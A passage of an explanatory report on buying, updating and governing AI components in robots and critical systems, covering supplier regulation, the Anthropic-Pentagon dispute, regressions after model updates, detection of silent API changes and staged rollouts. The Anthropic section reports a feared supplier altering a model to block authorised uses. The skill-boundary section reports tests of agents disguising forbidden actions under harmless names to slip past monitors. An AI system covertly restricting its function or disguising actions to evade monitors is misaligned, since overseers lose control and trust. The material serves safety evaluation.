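The regime is also limited to the services that matter to the whole financial system, not everything a designated supplier does. It mainly addresses disruption, so it suits a model that stops working better than one that keeps running but gives slightly worse answers about loans. The FCA stresses that firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers, so designation doesn't replace a contract.

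Reed and colleagues also warn that foreign governments may object when British regulators impose duties on their companies, and that the regulators may lack the expertise to interpret the information they collect. They suggest that AI suppliers might have to do some of that analysis. This would provide the expertise but give suppliers a large part in judging their own risks, and the inquiries into the 737 MAX showed how such self-assessment can fail. Microsoft, which funded the research, is one of the designated suppliers.

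### The Air Force's interface

A buyer has much more bargaining power if it can replace its supplier. The US Air Force is trying to preserve that option for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside crewed fighters. It buys the aircraft separately from the software that controls their missions. The government owns the interface between them, called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, and every software supplier must comply with it continuously.

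This would have been difficult in the early 2010s. In *Designing Unmanned Systems with Greater Autonomy*, Gonzales and Harting (2014) found that each US programme for uncrewed systems had developed its own architecture. They thought a single architecture for air, land and sea was too difficult in the near term, and proposed a partially open architecture for aircraft, which would let engineers insert new autonomy modules.

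*Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the Air Force tested RTX Collins software on a General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI software on an Anduril aircraft. These tests show that the aircraft's maker doesn't have to supply the autonomy software. They are weaker evidence that the Air Force can replace one program with another on the same aircraft, which it would need to do to change suppliers.

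According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the Air Force can buy software licences from a pool of six companies at any point over six years. Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI, are competing in the first of two six-month phases. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, but the others will stay in the pool. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its operators' needs, judged partly on their feedback.

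Tying payment to operators' feedback gives a supplier a reason to keep improving, but that feedback is less precise than a test with a fixed number of permitted misses. The supplier might also neglect rare failures that operators haven't encountered yet. Each combination of software and aircraft still needs testing even when the interface is shared, because two programs can exchange the same messages with an aircraft and still fly it differently.

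Most adopters buy too little to copy the whole arrangement. The Air Force intends to field about 1,000 of these aircraft, enough to persuade six companies to build to its interface. A small robot maker could still define its own interface to the detector and use it to test a second supplier's detector. That would cost extra, but it would make a threat to switch suppliers credible.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

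Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, but the two later failed to agree on how the department could use Anthropic's Claude models. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

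The US government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026. President Donald Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the company was endangering national security, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The defence department based the label on two separate legal grounds, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with opposite results.

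In August a federal judge in California ruled against the department on one of the designations. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work, including by contractors. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

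Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing functions that the department considered necessary and authorised by the contract. An adopter can't plan around a component if the supplier may disable part of it after a disagreement. Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. A supplier in its position can also argue that the law may permit uses for which its model isn't reliable enough, and that it shouldn't have to take part in uses it considers seriously harmful.

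Better drafting might have made this dispute less damaging, but probably couldn't have prevented it, because the two sides wanted different things. Both positions are also hard to turn into testable clauses, because people disagree about which military uses are lawful and how much human involvement keeps a weapon from being fully autonomous. A contract could at least give examples of permitted and prohibited uses, name someone to decide doubtful cases, and forbid the supplier from secretly changing the model to enforce its own interpretation. It could also require the supplier to keep the service running for a fixed period after a disagreement, so the adopter has time to test a replacement.

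Defence contractors that had built Claude into products for the Pentagon had to replace it for that work, even if they had no dispute with Anthropic. A promise from Anthropic not to withdraw the service wouldn't have helped, because the customer had banned Claude. The contractors would have needed a second model that they had already tested in the same product.

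## Adding, replacing and updating components in a running system

Suppose a robot maker's contract gives it 90 days' notice of each new version of the person detector it buys, and the supplier's tests show that the latest version is more accurate than the old one. Installing a better component can still make the robot worse, because the rest of the robot has adapted to the old component's mistakes.

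### Better components, worse systems

In the simplest case, two errors cancel out. Suppose a robot averages the readings of two distance sensors, one that reads 1 metre too long and one that reads 1 metre too short. The average is correct. If one supplier corrects its sensor, the average becomes wrong by half a metre.

Engineers can easily fix that by adjusting the robot. But some problems remain even after they retrain everything that depends on the new component. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls updates that cause such problems self-defeating improvements, and reports them in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. One model compares the two images and estimates each object's disparity, which is how far it shifts sideways between them. Nearer objects shift further, so other software can turn the disparities into a three-dimensional map. Separate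 detectors then look for cars and pedestrians in the map.

The researchers replaced the disparity model with a more accurate one and retrained the detectors on its output. They tried two detector designs and scored each by average precision, where higher is better.

| Measure | Old disparity model | New disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity error (lower is better) | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Cars, first detector | 39.91 | 38.75 |
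| Cars, second detector | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, first detector | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, second detector | 43.02 | 43.10 |

Car detection probably got worse because most of the cars were more than 20 metres away, where the new model's error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2. For objects within 20 metres, its error fell from 1.32 to 1.21.

The pedestrian result is stranger, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was better. But the detectors had also been trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier, and this seems to have made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers trained the first detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20, which was about its original score. An adopter that bought the detector with fixed weights couldn't have retrained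 it to recover that score.

This was one replacement tested on one set of driving data, but later studies found similar effects elsewhere. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) connected models that predict other road users' movements to software that plans a car's path, and tested the combination in simulation. More accurate predictions didn't always lead to better driving, and in some cases a model with up to 86 per cent fewer parameters did as well or better. One reason is that standard accuracy tests score a single prediction per scene, while a car needs a new prediction every moment and drives badly if the predictions keep changing.

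Improvements can also interfere with each other. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) tested four changes to a coding agent. Three of them helped on their own, with gains that added up to 11.1 percentage points. The fourth, a new set of standing instructions, made the agent worse by 2.3 points on its own. All four together gained only 7.3 points. Several of the changes made the agent recheck its work, so combining them wasted effort.

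Changes that are each safe alone can do lasting damage when made together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects faked medical images and improves itself in rounds. In one round it accepted seven such changes. Afterwards it recognised 94 per cent of real images but only 72 per cent of fakes, and ten more rounds didn't repair the damage.

Some engineering methods, such as the one in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), assume that a better model in one position never makes the others perform worse. This makes it practical to choose the models one at a time, which is a reasonable way to find a promising combination, but the adopter still has to test the chosen models together.

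### How 92 per cent can be worse than 90

An update can be dangerous even when it raises overall accuracy, because the new version may fail in cases the old one got right. Suppose the old detector is right in 90 per cent of a set of difficult cases and the new one in 92 per cent. The new one could be correcting the old one's errors in 7 per cent of the set while introducing new errors in 5 per cent.

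The robot maker has spent two years studying the old detector's errors. It found, for example, that the detector often missed people in dark clothing, so it added a heat sensor. Its safeguards together catch 90 per cent of these errors. Suppose that with a new version of the detector, they still catch 90 per cent of the old errors that remain but none of the new ones, because the new version misses people whose clothing keeps in their heat, and the heat sensor misses them too.

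| Per 1,000 difficult cases | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 920 |
| Errors the old version also made | 100 | 30 |
| New errors | 0 | 50 |
| Errors that the safeguards miss | 10 | 53 |

Although the detector makes a fifth fewer errors, the robot makes more than five times as many as before. To keep the robot as safe as it was, the safeguards would have to catch 43 of the 50 new errors, which they were not designed to do.

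A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as a share of all cases, which is 5 per cent here. Other researchers divide by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 5.6 per cent, so an adopter should ask which definition a supplier uses.

Negative flips, in which an update makes a model get wrong what it used to get right, are common in language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied six updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 percentage points. On one set of 500 programming tasks, each of the five main updates still caused 17 to 40 negative flips. In a general-knowledge test, an old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

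Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign of which answers an update was likely to break, such as low confidence from the new model. No sign worked across all tasks and updates. They then tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they highlight, by 1.8 points. In the other two, the old model's mistakes offset most or all of the benefit.

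A supplier can reduce negative flips, which are inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, during training. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that blending the old and new weights cut negative flips to as little as a third while keeping the new model's accuracy. *MUSCLE* (2024) adds a small trained module that keeps the new model closer to the old one. It also reports that flips were most frequent when the new model was only slightly better, so a minor update isn't necessarily safe.

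### Remote services that change without notice

An adopter that uses a remote service may never be able to compare versions. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that providers do not always list the changes when they update hosted models, and that they retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release. Instructions written for the old model may then produce different behaviour in the new one.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) measured the effect of changing the model while keeping its instructions fixed. The models rated how well passages of text answer search queries. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with human ratings fell from 55.8 to 35.6 per cent on one set of queries and from 60.3 to 38.7 per cent on another. Yu and colleagues report that the update lost 28.0 per cent of the older model's correct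 ratings, but that would be too few to account for the overall fall of about 21 points. The figure makes sense only as a share of all ratings, which would be nearly half of the correct ones. With a different set of instructions, the same replacement slightly improved agreement.

The study also covered the switch from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, which Google made automatically for some users in October 2026. Overall agreement barely changed, but 2.3 per cent of ratings went from right to wrong. An adopter making 10,000 such requests a day would get 230 new errors a day, with no notice of the switch in its own software.

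Other changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them. At their peak, the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. A provider might also store a model's weights at lower precision to save money.

An adopter can detect many such changes without seeing the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a statistical comparison of two sets of answers. The adopter proceeds as follows:

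1. It sends a fixed set of prompts to a version it trusts and saves several answers to each. The trusted version can be a copy of published weights, or the same service at an earlier date.
2. It sends the same prompts to the service it wants to check.
3. It measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same word or word fragment.
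4. It shuffles the answers between the sets many times and repeats the measurement. If the real difference is larger than in 95 per cent of the shuffles, the adopter concludes that the two models differ.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4 per cent of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to check 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

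A test that misses nearly a quarter of alterations needs repeating, but each repeat risks a false alarm. An adopter that ran the test every hour would get about 438 false alarms a year, because 5 per cent of its 8,760 tests would report a change that hadn't happened. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this with a test that accumulates evidence over time, so the adopter can keep checking without the number of false alarms growing in this way.

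Newer methods are also much cheaper. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and some services reveal the highest ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x" and records these probabilities, which shift slightly after almost any change to the model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the 2024 method. The method detected changes as small as one step of further training, and monitoring 189 services for more than four months revealed 37 likely changes. However, only 23 per cent of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a popular gateway, reveal the probabilities.

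For services that do not provide word probabilities, the 2026 study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues uses prompts for which two possible next words are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change to the model can then change which word it produces, so the adopter needs only the words to check for changes. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that work without the probabilities, and the researchers tried it on 131 services.

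None of these tests shows whether a change matters to the adopter. A harmless change of processor can set off an alarm, while a model that has become worse only at reading drug names may give the usual answers to the test prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the 2024 test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested. An adopter should respond to an alarm by repeating its own tests, and should include prompts from its own work.

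### Introducing a new version step by step

An adopter that controls the update can limit the damage by introducing the new version gradually. Suppose the robot maker has 500 robots, each working 16 hours a day.

Updating a detector starts with an impact analysis, which lists everything that uses the detector's output and every assumption the new version might break. For example, the braking software may rely on receiving a report every tenth of a second. For a software agent, the list should include the notes the old model saved for later use. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing the new model on those notes before the switch. Engineers use the analysis to decide what to test, but it can't include a dependency nobody knows about, such as a heat sensor that happens to compensate for one detector's errors.

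The engineers next run regression tests, using the same recordings for both versions. They should count negative flips separately for each condition, because an average would show only a net improvement if the new version corrected 70 errors and introduced 50. They should also run the complete robot software, not just the detector. These tests show which known cases have become worse, but not how the new version handles situations missing from the recordings.

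The engineers can then run the new version on working robots while the old version stays in control, and the robot records every disagreement between them. In the example above, the versions disagree in about 120 of every 1,000 difficult cases, so people need to review only those. This gives evidence from real sites and weather at little risk, as long as the robot's computer can run both versions without slowing down. But it does not reveal errors that both versions make, such as missing the same person.

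Parallel running, like testing on recorded drives, can't show what would have happened if the new version had been in control, but evidence from both is still useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) covers eight driving systems and finds that their ranking on recorded drives closely matched their ranking in simulated driving, with a correlation of 0.90, although some systems changed places. The correlation was much weaker, at 0.45, for the recorded collision score alone. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) found correlations of only 0.42 to 0.66 for driving models that combine vision and language.

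A limited release provides the missing evidence by putting a few robots under the new version's control, but it yields few operating hours. Suppose the new version causes a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours on average. Five robots would work 1,120 hours in two weeks, which gives about an 11 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The full fleet works 8,000 hours a day, so it would average almost one failure a day. The maker should therefore enlarge the release in several stages, and choose the first sites for their variety rather than for how friendly their customers are.

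Monitoring continues after the full release. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), which draws on a year of running such systems in a large business, found that measuring each model separately did not reveal problems in the whole system. The robots' maker should track emergency stops, near misses and how often people step in. But if a robot fails to detect a person and drives past without touching them, it leaves no record unless another sensor detects the person.

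The last safeguard is rollback, which means restoring the old version. The maker needs to keep the old weights with their matching settings and calibration, and to rehearse the procedure on a real robot, because an untested rollback may fail. Rollback also requires that the machine can still receive instructions. It can't undo an injury, and it may bring back a security flaw that the update fixed. It also causes new regressions. In the study by Yu and colleagues, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 made 6.7 per cent of ratings newly wrong, but moving back would have made 21.8 per cent newly wrong.

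### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon software, which protects business computers from attack. By Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world.

The update changed only a file that described suspicious behaviour to look for, not the program. CrowdStrike's own analysis, published that August, traces the crash to a file format with 21 fields, when the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files accepted anything in the last field, so the program never looked for the missing value. The new file set a specific condition there, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist. Because the program ran in the Windows kernel, this crashed the whole computer.

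CrowdStrike's checking tool passed the file because the tool was also designed for a program that supplied 21 values. The company also relied on its tests of the format in March and on several earlier files that had worked. As with Ariane 5, earlier successes were evidence only about the conditions that had already occurred.

A limited release would almost certainly have caught the fault, since it crashed computers almost immediately. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But neither precaution applied to these files, which went to everyone at once so that customers could respond quickly to new attacks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it. But many of the crashed computers could no longer start properly, so technicians had to repair them by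 hand. The company has since begun releasing these files in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, arguing that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the file on a single computer. Delta also said it had turned off automatic updates. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's slow recovery on the airline's own systems and decisions, and said their contract limited its liability to a few million dollars, at most about 2 per cent of the claimed loss.

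The dispute over the cap depends largely on how careless CrowdStrike was, because Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence. In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to pursue its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, along with part of a fraud claim. The judge did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or what it might owe.

### Changes that regulators accept in advance

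Staged introduction takes time, and a regulator that reviewed every retraining from the beginning would add much more. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets makers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance, under a law passed in December 2022. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. According to the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, the plan has three parts:

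1. a description of the planned changes;
2. a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results that the new version must achieve; and
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect each other.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner. The company could then release a retrained version without another application, but only if it passes the agreed tests. Adding a new purpose, such as finding tumours, would need a separate application.

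If the plan's only test is 90 per cent accuracy, the update in the earlier example passes with 92 per cent despite its new errors. A better plan would also limit negative flips, especially for the most dangerous conditions. The hospital still has to check its own safeguards, because the FDA reviews the device and not the hospital's procedures.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. A change that the provider planned and documented in the original conformity assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't require a new assessment.

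UN Regulation No. 156 focuses on how vehicle manufacturers manage software updates. An approval authority checks the manufacturer's update management system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must identify which vehicles it suits, which other systems depend on the changed software, and whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the update. Vehicles carry identification numbers for their approved software, so an inspector can check which version is installed.

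The regulation also requires that a vehicle be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if a wireless update fails or stops halfway. This doesn't protect against an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle worse at detecting pedestrians. The manufacturer has to find such a fault through its own tests and monitoring.

### Certificates that depend on current performance

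These schemes decide in advance which changes are acceptable. Some researchers would go further and make permission to operate depend on the system's current performance. In *Future Vision of Dynamic Certification Schemes for Autonomous Systems*, Kusnirakova and Buhnova (2023) argue that current certification doesn't adequately reflect software changes or cooperation between vehicles. They make six suggestions and outline a three-layer framework for governing autonomous systems, including future certification schemes. The framework is conceptual, and they haven't tested it.

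The company Wybe Labs made a much more specific proposal in September 2026. In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose checking the AI model, then the whole robot, and finally whether a particular robot may do one kind of task at one site. A robot could therefore be allowed to deliver meals in one care home but not in the one next door.

To earn permission to deliver meals with limited supervision, the robot would need at least 400 supervised hours at the site and no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. It would also have to follow its emergency procedure correctly at least 98 per cent of the time and have no unresolved serious incidents. If its performance later fell below the required level, the system would automatically suspend the permission and reduce the robot's autonomy by one level. An injury that needed treatment would revoke the permission. ConSerts also adjust what a machine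 may do, but they use current conditions rather than weeks of results.

Automatic suspension is an advantage over a certificate that stays valid until somebody reviews it. But the 400-hour threshold is weak because it allows only one intervention. A robot whose true rate is twice the limit, an average of two interventions in 400 hours, would still have one or none by chance about 41 per cent of the time. Eide and Holt acknowledge that the figures are proposals without experimental support, and nobody has tested the complete scheme.

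Performance-based suspension also reacts only after something has gone wrong. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending a software agent as soon as its provider releases a new model version and reinstating it only after new tests. This stricter rule is safer if the adopter knows about the release, but an unannounced change wouldn't trigger it unless the adopter also monitored the service. An adopter whose provider released a version every month might also spend much of the year retesting.

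### New robot skills within declared limits

Robots can now add skills after delivery, from a store or by writing them from experience. The people who approved the robot could not have examined a skill that didn't exist yet. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead approving a fixed boundary that states what the robot is for, what it may do, which bodies it may control and who may change these rules.

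Each new skill declares the effects it needs, such as reading a file, changing a record or spending money. If all of them fall within the boundary, the robot can add the skill by itself and log the addition. If the skill needs anything more, the operator must sign a change to the boundary. While the robot works, separate software checks each action's real effect, so the robot can't get around the boundary by giving a forbidden action a harmless name.

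The researchers tested this last part in software with 32 attempts to disguise forbidden actions. A monitor that checked only the names of actions let 75 per cent through. One that examined the text of a command let 50 per cent through, and one that examined the file locations in a command let 25 per cent through. A monitor that followed what each command did as it ran stopped all 32.

This is good evidence for checking effects instead of names, but it comes from only 32 attempts, none involving a physical robot. The researchers also built a research system with methods for admitting skills, releasing updates in stages and returning to an earlier approved state. They know of no demonstration in which one robot was managed this way for its whole working life.

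Physical effects will be harder to limit than changes to files. An arm movement that the boundary permits may be harmless in an empty room but dangerous beside a child. The boundary would need limits on speed, force and distance from people, and the robot would need sensors to enforce them. Qin and colleagues accept that their guarantee holds only if the monitor correctly identifies every effect, which no method can ensure for unrestricted programs. They suggest restricting the robot to a set of well-defined actions.

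### Who may halt a shared component

When many companies use the same component, one faulty update can affect all of them, so somebody has to be able to stop the update. Suppose five companies each run 500 robots with the detector that fails once in 10,000 hours. Together the robots have about four dangerous failures a day, but each company averages fewer than one a day and may treat each one as an isolated case. If all five companies report their incidents to the supplier, it is the most likely to notice the pattern.

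The supplier could therefore have a switch that disables the detector everywhere. That would be the fastest response, but the supplier doesn't know what each robot is doing. Stopping can be safe for a robot in an aisle but not for one that is blocking a fire exit or holding a load above someone's head. If an employee used the switch by mistake or an attacker stole the key, 2,500 robots would stop at once, much as the CrowdStrike update stopped computers. After the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, some adopters would also refuse to give a supplier that power.

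A safer arrangement would let the supplier stop new installations and send every adopter an urgent warning, while each adopter decides how to halt its own machines. The adopter could prepare a reduced mode in advance, such as driving slowly enough for a simple distance sensor to prevent a collision. It could also agree that its robots will enter this mode automatically if nobody responds to a warning within, say, 15 minutes. This would protect people at night and at weekends, though a false warning would still slow every fleet.

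A regulator needs the power to act when a company won't. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars in other states too, and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. California's decision was fairly simple because one company developed the software and ran the fleet. If several companies used the same detector, the regulator would first have to find out who they were and which version each had. Few industries outside aviation require suppliers to keep such a list, so an order to halt a component might not reach everyone who uses it.
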